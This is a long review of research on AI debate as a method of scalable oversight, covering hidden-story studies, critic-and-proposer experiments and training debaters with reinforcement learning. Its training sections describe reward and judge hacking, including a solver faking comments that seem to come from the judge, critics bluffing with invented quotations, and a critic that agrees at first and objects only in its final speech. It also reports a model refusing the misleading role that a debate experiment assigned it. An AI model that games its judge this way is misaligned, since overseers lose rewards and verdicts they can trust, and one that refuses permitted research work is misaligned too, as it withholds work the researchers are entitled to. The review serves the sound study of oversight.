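These results weaken two explanations for why the 2023 study succeeded. Human judges given exactly three rounds and no questions did at least as well as Michael's judges, who could have as many rounds and ask as many questions as they liked. But the two studies used different debaters, and nobody varied the number of rounds for human judges. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the project, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven said they would have found more than three rounds useful.

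### Quotations or arguments?

The main objection to both studies is that the debates may have worked by giving the judge evidence. When the answer is in a text the judge can't see, two people searching it for quotations will help the judge even if neither exposes any bad reasoning. The 2018 argument for debate depends on the debaters exposing flaws in each other's cases.

Both studies gave quotations special status. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marked it as verified if the words matched. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

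To see how much the quotations mattered, the researchers ran debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, did worst with arguments alone, which is unsurprising, since nothing then prevented the debaters from making things up. It did best with quotations alone. Adding arguments made it less accurate because they helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. This is a problem for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since the honest debater had two more rounds in which to expose any misleading argument.

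*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, measures the contribution of rebuttal more directly. On the same kind of questions, with the story hidden, the study compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

| What the model judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
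| Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| A debate with rebuttals | 77% |

Debate has a nine-point advantage over a single consultant, and seven of those points remain when neither side can answer the other. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, since the debaters and consultants were also trained differently. One-round debates, which allow no rebuttal, were as accurate as two-round debates.

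An example from that study shows why a rebuttal can be hard for the judge to use. The question is why a family is traveling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and quotes a character called Reba saying "We can have all the babies we want." The other says they want to make money, and quotes Grampa talking about the hundred million dollars he made. The quotation check confirms that both quotations are in the story, but not that they mean what the debaters say. In the second round, each debater accuses the other of misreading, and both accusations are plausible because neither quotation makes the family's reason clear. The judge would need the surrounding pages to decide between them.

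A judge who cannot read the story has only the transcript to go on, but the transcript includes verified quotations, and the judge can rely on those while paying little attention to the reasoning. Khan's human judges seem to have done something like this, since 13 of the 16 surveyed said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding. This is a reason to doubt the account in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which says that hiding the story forces the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments and so makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill.

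The objection doesn't explain why judges in the 2023 study were less accurate in human consultancies than in debates, even though the consultants quoted more of the story per round and over more rounds. The judges lacked the evidence that a dishonest consultant had reason to leave out and that an opponent would have supplied. Michael and his coauthors also suggest that a judge can learn something when an opponent fails to refute a claim, even if nobody quotes anything to support it.

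Debate therefore does more than add text, but most of its measured benefit comes from having someone search for evidence for each side. This search would help a supervisor who has a million pages of records. It doesn't require many rounds, and it would help much less with a proof or a computer program that the judge can see in full but can't follow.

The tests that separate quotations from arguments all used model judges, except for the 2022 studies, in which people could also consult the story. Nobody has shown human judges only the quotations from a debate like those of 2023. This gap matters because people may get more out of rebuttals than GPT-4-Turbo does. In the human studies, the honest side's failure to answer its opponent contributed to 21% of wrong verdicts after Michael's debates and 26% after Khan's, so at least some judges apparently wanted a rebuttal they didn't get.

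### How much of the prediction held

Christiano expected that debates with several rounds could handle these questions. He was largely right, if handling them means bringing people who haven't read the story close to the accuracy of people who have. Simple debates were enough, with fewer than three rounds on average for Michael's judges and three for Khan's. The most pessimistic reading of the 2022 results, that people can't explain what they know about a story in a way that helps anyone else, now looks wrong.

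In the tests that hid the story from the judge and varied the number of rounds, model judges were no more accurate after several rounds than after one. These results don't support the idea that more rounds were what had been missing.

Michael's judges still had a 16% error rate. The debaters rated how defensible each official answer was, and from these ratings the researchers estimated that perfect judges would agree with the answer key about 92.5% of the time, so roughly half of the error came from the questions themselves and half from the debates. Khan's judges were wrong in 12% of debates. Khan's team had kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so they expected people who could read the story to score above the 89% that readers score on the hard subset as a whole, but they didn't test this.

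When Khan's team discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. When they combined several judges' verdicts on each question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy reached between 95% and 98%. But there were only 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two answers.

The errors that remained after Khan's debates had similar causes to those in 2023. In 67% of the remaining errors, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, sometimes overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Better debaters should reduce the first problem but may not solve the second, which Beth Barnes had warned about in the thread under Bowman's 2022 post. In her own debates about a short story, people often couldn't say what in the text had convinced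 them that it implied something. Even when they could, the evidence might be spread over many weak quotations.

In both studies, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was knowledge. Irving made this point in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, adding that in other tasks the debaters might instead reason better than the judge. Khan and his coauthors had tried some tasks of that sort before settling on hidden stories. When GPT-4 debated in front of a weaker model that could see everything, the judge did no better than it had alone.

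## Debates in which the judge sees everything

A judge who can read an entire problem may still be unable to solve it. The debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal, so they can help only by pointing out something the judge missed or by offering reasoning the judge can follow. Early studies found little sign of such help. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured large gains for some pairs of models, but nearly all of the gain came from one reply to a proposed answer, and later rounds made no measurable difference.

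### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran three-round debates on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. Three sets were about articles that the judge couldn't see. The judge saw everything in the other six, which covered school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, a mixture of academic subjects, and college questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were that model and three weaker ones.

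Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. It is harder for debate to improve on a judge answering alone when nothing is hidden from the judge, and on the five text-only sets the result depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than without it (*p* = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (*p* = 0.1). Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The researchers thought GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the fairest tests because both were weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. They concluded that debate brought a small benefit or none.

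The researchers also read 12 of the strongest judge's wrong verdicts on the logic questions, which state a set of facts, such as "Fae is a cat," and ask whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, though the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. More speeches would not obviously have helped it. This fits the finding that three rounds worked no better than one, which the researchers called a mildly negative sign for debate. They added that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what the opponent had said earlier.

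The results were more encouraging when the researchers considered only the cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, the model was right on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden. A lone adviser persuaded the judge about as easily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

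### Programming questions for people who cannot program

A group at New York University wanted a much wider gap in skill. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which five people with no programming experience saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. They could question the models and search the web.

The group ran two small pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. In each pilot, judges were right in eight of the ten debates. They were right in all ten consultancies in the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser, and in nine in the second, which used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus.

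Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. It looks like a base-conversion routine, but it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222, while a correct conversion would return 22, which was one of the options.

There were too few verdicts for the gap between debate and consultancy to mean much. In its postmortem, the group doesn't treat the outcome as evidence against debate, because the dishonest models were too easy to catch. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world", and it appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic. Claude 3 Opus often refused to mislead the judge or switched to the correct side. It was more willing to defend wrong answers to hard questions, but on those the honest debater also made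 many mistakes. Debate can't improve much on consultancy when the consultant hardly ever fools the judge. The group dropped the project in that form and suggested that future studies would need models trained to mislead convincingly.

### A proposer and a critic

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako let every debater choose its own position, so none was forced to lie. Debate beat consultancy in one of 16 combinations of task, model and format, and lost in 11. When both debaters had written faulty programs, one judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. The researchers thought that seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections had led the judge to assume that one of them must be right.

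They later attributed the programming result largely to faulty tests. One problem was to list the dates in a range, including both endpoints. For January 1 to January 10, both debaters produced ten dates and the judge approved, but the benchmark's correct answer was set at nine, so the approval counted as a mistake. Faulty tests can't explain the poor results on the study's other task, a set of visual puzzles with reliable answers, where debate won in only one of eight combinations.

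Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 study used stronger models and cleaner tasks. A proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is correct and gives its reasons. The proposer and critic then write two rounds of speeches, both writing at the same time in each round, and neither may change its position. A weaker judge reads the problem and the whole exchange, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

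The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid counts as correct if it matches the answer exactly.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when most solutions are right. If 60.8% of them are, a judge who accepts everything is 60.8% accurate without having judged anything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1. For the label "correct", the F1 score is

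F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts, and *FN* the number of right ones it rejects. The same formula, with right and wrong swapped, gives a score for the label "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

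In June the team added three sets of mathematics debates, which they reported in a post (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*). Here are the macro-F1 scores for all eight pairings, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | With the proposer's defense (consultancy) | With the critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
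| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
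| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In three of the five pairings in the May study, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. In the other two, the difference was close to zero, although the researchers could have missed a gain of three to five points.

The most impressive result is from Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself but labeled about 92% of the proposed solutions correctly after a debate, up from 76% when it saw the solution alone. Debate did better than consultancy because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions (8.3% of all verdicts, down from 18.3% with consultancy) without rejecting more correct ones. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce them.

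The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. In the programming debates, the prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and build an independent check. When the researchers deleted those instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the consultancy score rose by eight points and the debate score hardly changed, which left debate ahead by 7.3 points. They consider this the more reliable estimate. They didn't repeat the puzzle debates with a simpler prompt, so those gains may also depend on the wording.

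In mathematics, debate beat consultancy significantly on two of the three pairings. This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, because on all three the proposer's defense had made the judge worse than it was with the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen pairing scored higher with a debate than with the solution alone. One cause was that the researchers graded only the final answer. Models often reached correct answers through invalid steps, so a critic could find a real flaw in a solution that counted as right.

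Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 human debates, commented on the post that macro-F1 favors judges who give both verdicts about equally often. Judges accept more answers in consultancy, so debate might score higher only because its verdicts are more balanced. The team replied with ordinary accuracy figures. On the three pairings that had improved in May, debate still led consultancy by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points, a smaller lead than under macro-F1.

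### What the critic must add

A critic may not help even when checking an answer is easier than finding one. In all five of the original pairings, the debater was better at checking than at solving, but two of the pairings didn't benefit. The debater solved 60% to 74% of the problems, and as critic it judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic labeled solutions with how well the judge did when it saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the pairings that improved. In those that did not, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much.

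The researchers tested this by giving the larger Qwen model's debates to a stronger judge, the same model that had written the speeches. The score for full debate stayed at about 84, while consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5 because the new judge could find more of the errors without a critic. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer significant.

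They also argue that the judge has to check the critic's objection rather than just accept or summarize it. They had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code. In the pairings that benefited, judges had done so in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached after reading a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own work 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

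A programming task shows how a critic can lead the judge to a useful check. The program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*, or answer "No" if no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other node hangs directly from the root. The proposer's program rejected a total as too small only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the program through the examples in the problem statement, found that they worked, and accepted it. In the debate, the critic brought up the lower bound. The judge rederived it, tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

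In a gpt-oss debate about another task, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when *n* = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge made a table of test cases in which it credited the program with a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program didn't have. It then accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

Still, the evidence that checking itself matters is weak. There were only five pairings, and the two judges who checked least also had the critics with least to offer, so the data can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the critic. Nobody has compared Claude's ratings with those of human readers. In the same team's June follow-up, Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurred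 because the questions critics get wrong are harder. But the researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though its verdicts nearly always showed some independent work.

Telling a weak judge to check more carefully doesn't solve the problem. In one debate, the proposer and critic rightly agreed that a program was correct. The judge, told to construct its own test, reported a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevents. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' better reasoning with their own.

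If the judge mostly adopts the critic's opinion, the verdict can be only about as good as the critic. Their error rates were indeed similar. The Gemini critic misjudged 9.1% of the solutions, and the judge who had read the debate misjudged 8.3%. Relying on the critic is fine if the critic is honest, but debate is supposed to work even when one debater is trying to deceive the judge, and no debater in this study had a reason to do that. Michael therefore described the format as "a scaffolded grader" and said that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The team agreed that their debates weren't adversarial and said they planned to train models under both kinds of rules.

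Critics rejected correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates but in fewer than 2% of the puzzle debates. The researchers suggest that an invented bug can look plausible to a judge who can't run the program, while a false rule about a puzzle soon conflicts with the worked examples. Research plans and policy arguments have neither tests nor worked examples, so false objections may be more common there and harder to recognize, though the study didn't include such tasks.

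### Taking away the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested what the later rounds contributed by showing the judge only the problem, the solution and the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge's verdict matched its verdict after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. With Gemini, the two extra rounds changed one verdict out of 120. Across the five pairings, adding the rebuttals changed the error rate by at most 1.1 percentage points, raising it in one pairing and lowering it in the others.

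The rebuttals did influence the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the proposer's solution to accepting it. The changes were wrong about as often as they were right.

Extra rounds also raise the cost, from 13 cents per puzzle for a single critique to about 49 cents for a full Gemini debate. The researchers recommend the single critique for anyone who wants a model to label answers and isn't training the debaters.

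Elasky's test is the most direct evidence against extra rounds from any study in which the judge saw everything, but it covers a narrow case. The critic writes its first statement after reading the solution, so that statement is already a reply. In the first 2022 study, by contrast, the writers never saw each other's arguments. Elasky's test therefore shows that a second and third exchange add nothing once the critic has replied, but it doesn't show that replies are useless.

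These tasks also need few rounds in principle. A finished program is an argument with every step written out, and a critic can refute it with one failing input. Christiano expected complicated debates on questions where the case for an answer is too large to present at once, but a contest program of a few dozen lines can be presented in full.

The rules also made rebuttals less useful, because a critic that discovered its own mistake couldn't withdraw its objection. In one puzzle debate, the critic misread the proposer's correct grid and objected to a 7 that wasn't there. The proposer quoted the row again, with no 7 in it, and the critic repeated the objection. An exchange like this can help only a judge who checks the row.

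Sometimes a later speech did contain the decisive point. In the gpt-oss debate about *n* = 0, the critic used its final speech to name the failing case, which is what the extra round was for, but the judge carelessly answered an earlier, different objection. Kenton's team had found the same failure in the logic questions.

None of these models had been trained to debate. The team offers two explanations for its result but can't tell from its data which is right. Later rounds may add nothing, in which case developers should train critics to write one good critique. Or today's models may be unable to use the later rounds, but would learn to if winning depended on it. The 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which an added round helped most when the judge was weak, give some support to the second explanation.

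### Wider gaps in ability

In every pairing that Elasky's team tested, the judge and debaters came from the same developer and were fairly close in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the ability gap grows. They had language models of widely different strength debate over three rounds and judge one another's debates. They gave each model two chess-style ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

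Models that were stronger overall were better judges, but they were not better at getting judges to choose wrong answers. The researchers had expected this of an adversarial format, since the same model argues both sides and any extra skill is also available to the honest debater. On its face, this suggests that a competent judge won't be overwhelmed merely because the debaters improve.

From the fitted curves, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, when the debaters' general rating is 400 points above the judge's. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rate falls toward 50% as the gap widens further.

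This figure is an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. It is also based on 20 questions about common misconceptions. Kenton's team had examined some of a judge's errors on the set these questions came from, and traced half of them to ambiguous wording. The researchers also didn't test the judges without a debate, so a low success rate may be partly due to hard questions.

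The direction of the estimate does agree with the other studies. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B were too weak to make good use of what they read, while judges as strong as the debaters needed little help. The judges in between gained most clearly, as they could follow objections they would not have found themselves. Carro and colleagues found that people could also gain from debates by a more capable model. A supervisor far less able than the debaters might, like Gemma, be too weak to make good use of a debate. The debaters would then have to break their dispute into steps small enough for that supervisor to check.

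## Training models to debate

Most debaters so far have been people or prompted models, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to win debates against itself. Google DeepMind tried this with a capable language model in 2026. Training with debate gave more accurate answers to mathematics problems than training without it, but the critics also learned to mislead the judge.

A prompted debater defends a wrong answer because it was instructed to, and how well it does so depends on training it received for other purposes. To find out whether the incentive to win favors honesty, researchers have to reward a model for winning and see what it learns. NYU's Alignment Research Group began training debaters in 2024 to find out whether the rules of debate would still work once models had adapted to them.

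Training also changes the purpose of debate. Users can skip the debate once training is over, so the success of debate depends mainly on whether the trained model gets more answers right.

### Rewards from a judge

In reinforcement learning, each of a model's attempts at a task receives a numerical score called a reward, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. The reward can come from an answer key or, for tasks without one, from a judge's verdict.

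When a model learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing better work, researchers call it reward hacking, or judge hacking if the reward comes from a judge. A developer without an answer key may not notice, because the reward keeps rising.

The first attempts to train debaters were small. In the NYU group's preliminary experiments, with one speech per side, judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but the same happened in comparison conditions without a debate. The group's later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two-round debates about hidden stories. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants did not clearly improve it. Debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training as before. The trained consultants became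 repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

That study assigned each debater an answer to defend, so it could show that training improved the debates, but not that training improved the answers a model would choose for itself.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had an answer key, but in the debate runs they used it only to measure progress.

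The same model played both debaters. It wrote a solution as Alice and then a critique of that solution as Bob. Both could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. The judge then voted eight times, independently, on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was *r*, the fraction of votes that her answer was correct, and Bob's was 1 − *r*.

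The researchers named the versions of the game after the order of the speakers. In A, the judge read only Alice's solution. In AB, it also read Bob's critique, and in ABA, Alice wrote a rebuttal as well. A further run took its rewards from the answer key, as a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The highest accuracy on problems outside the training set was:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
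|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but this gain was only two percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

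The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. As training continued, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its highest level with a critic but fell without one. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability probably matters more than the two points.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

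*TP*, *FP* and *FN* mean the same as in the F1 score, and *TN* is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose 73 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 97, including 72 of the right ones. That judge gives the correct verdict 74 times, but its MCC is only 0.16 because it hardly distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones. In the DeepMind runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

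In version A, Alice fooled the judge by adding comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of solutions contained this trick when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In version AB, Alice didn't start faking these comments, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

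Bob's behavior shows why prompted debates can be a poor guide to trained ones. One set of instructions told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it argued just as it did when told to attack. Conceding loses votes, which lowers Bob's reward of 1 − *r* even when Alice is right.

The rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, accuracy started far lower but rose to about the usual peak, because correct solutions won more votes. In one early attempt, Alice wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The researchers call this a relatively mild test, and it doesn't show that debate would correct a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training.

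### An extra speech for a weaker judge

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, ABA showed no advantage over AB. The researchers attribute this to Bob's critique, which already kept the judge accurate and left little for a rebuttal to improve.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made it unlikely to solve a problem by itself, so it had to rely more on the debate. This time the versions clearly differed. The judge's MCC held up best in ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's accuracy on new problems followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal came close to the accuracy of training with the standard judge and a critique alone.

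This result is the best evidence that a later speech can help when the judge sees the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, detected no effect when they removed the rebuttals of untrained debaters. The benefit of a later speech also fits the example of the disputed total, in which a judge who can add up more numbers needs fewer rounds. But the experiment stopped at three speeches, so it provides little evidence about the long debates Christiano had in mind.

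It is also unclear why the rebuttal helped. In AB with the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. When Alice could reply, it also used bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had in AB. Alice's replies may have exposed some of Bob's bluffs, or the rebuttal may have helped because Bob no longer had the last word.

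### Critics that hack the judge

The debate results depended on limiting each critique and rebuttal to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players.

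A word limit can suppress good critiques along with padded ones, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. More rounds might let a critic explain an error in stages, but the study didn't test this.

Even a critic that knows the truth may have trouble persuading the judge of it. In a side experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to label solutions well when rewarded for labeling them correctly, but made slow progress when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The model could evidently tell many right solutions from wrong ones, so a lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

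Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest Bob, comparing him to a highly motivated defense attorney who argues the client's case whatever the truth is. If Bob attacks every solution, Alice has to write one that survives the attack, and only her solution is kept for later use. This works only if correct solutions survive more often than wrong ones, because Alice learns no mathematics from bluffs that work equally well against both.

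A smaller project at about the same time had this problem more severely. Kenton and colleagues describe the solver becoming more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. The project trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In one version, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. After about 50 training steps, the judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to say at first that the solution seemed right, then call it wrong in its last speech, when the solver could no longer respond.

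An extra round therefore gave this critic a new way to cheat. In DeepMind's ABA, the solver gave the extra speech. The number of speeches may matter less than who speaks last, but neither project tested both orders with the same models and judge.

The two teams explain the judge hacking differently. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and that its judge and critic were also near their limits. They think this led the other team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. DeepMind's problems were harder, so its model still had mathematics to learn, both as solver and as critic. The smaller project's researchers blamed their rules, under which the critic always gained by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, never gained by being honest, and had the last word.

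DeepMind's results support the criticism of the rules, since Bob had the same incentives in AB and also hacked the judge until the researchers limited Bob's speeches. But they show that these incentives don't have to ruin the training. The studies differ in their models, problems and length limits, so we can't yet tell which difference mattered most.

A third reinforcement learning experiment, reported by Guan and Hou in *When Debate Fails*, used different debate rules, in which an estimator evaluates competing provers. Its result was also negative, even though the researchers had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

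### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the effects of training without training any models. For each question, it collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. At the end of every possible debate, a judge estimated the chance that the solution was correct. This took more than 52,000 model calls and about $500 per question.

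The group used these scores to calculate what would happen if a debater drew *n* of its speeches at random and kept the one the judge liked best. If there are *N* speeches and one of them ranks *k*-th from the bottom, the chance of choosing it is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the draws ranks above this speech, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favorite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing *n* imitates stronger training. The researchers could also increase *n* separately for the solver and the critic, which is hard to arrange in real training.

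The experiments used 28 programming problems, colored-grid puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater and weaker open models as judges. When solutions were selected for the judge's approval alone, accuracy on the programming problems fell even as approval rose. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed this, and a critic also helped with the proofs. Adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy on the proofs but raised it further on the programming problems and puzzles, where these debates also did better than simply letting the solver think for longer.

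Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that collecting more critiques helped, mostly by allowing the judge's scores to be averaged over many of them. Picking the harshest critiques had a noticeable effect only on programming problems with a rebuttal.

In one of the programming problems, a walker moves at random on a star-shaped network, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The solver's formula is wrong. For a center with just two neighbors, it gives 6 steps, but the true figure is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first neighbor and an average of four more to reach the other. A weak critique also calculated 6 for this case and concluded that the formula happened to match. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger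 critique calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The group counts this as a successful counterexample, but the judge reached the correct verdict from a wrong number. It had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out the calculation to check it.

Arcadia's finding that a fixed critic is good enough conflicts with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic. Arcadia's method may be too weak to show what a trained critic adds. It can select only from speeches that a model already produces, whereas a model in training can find a trick that works on every problem and learn to use it routinely. The researchers suggest that a better critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to beat the ordinary one. Their estimates also became noisier as they selected more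 strongly, so they could have missed a small benefit. They had also turned off the debaters' private reasoning, which led critics to list several false errors before finding a real one. This may have made the judge less likely to accept the real one.

### Measuring the judge or the incentive

Earlier debate studies mostly measured how often the judge reached the correct verdict. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On simple mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be just as accurate without supervising anything, even though the protocol would not penalize a model that started lying.

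They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model defends it, and *p*𝒇 is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model defends that instead, the agent score difference is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒇

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, this comes to about 0.29. In OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. When equally skilled debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the model takes, so the new measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

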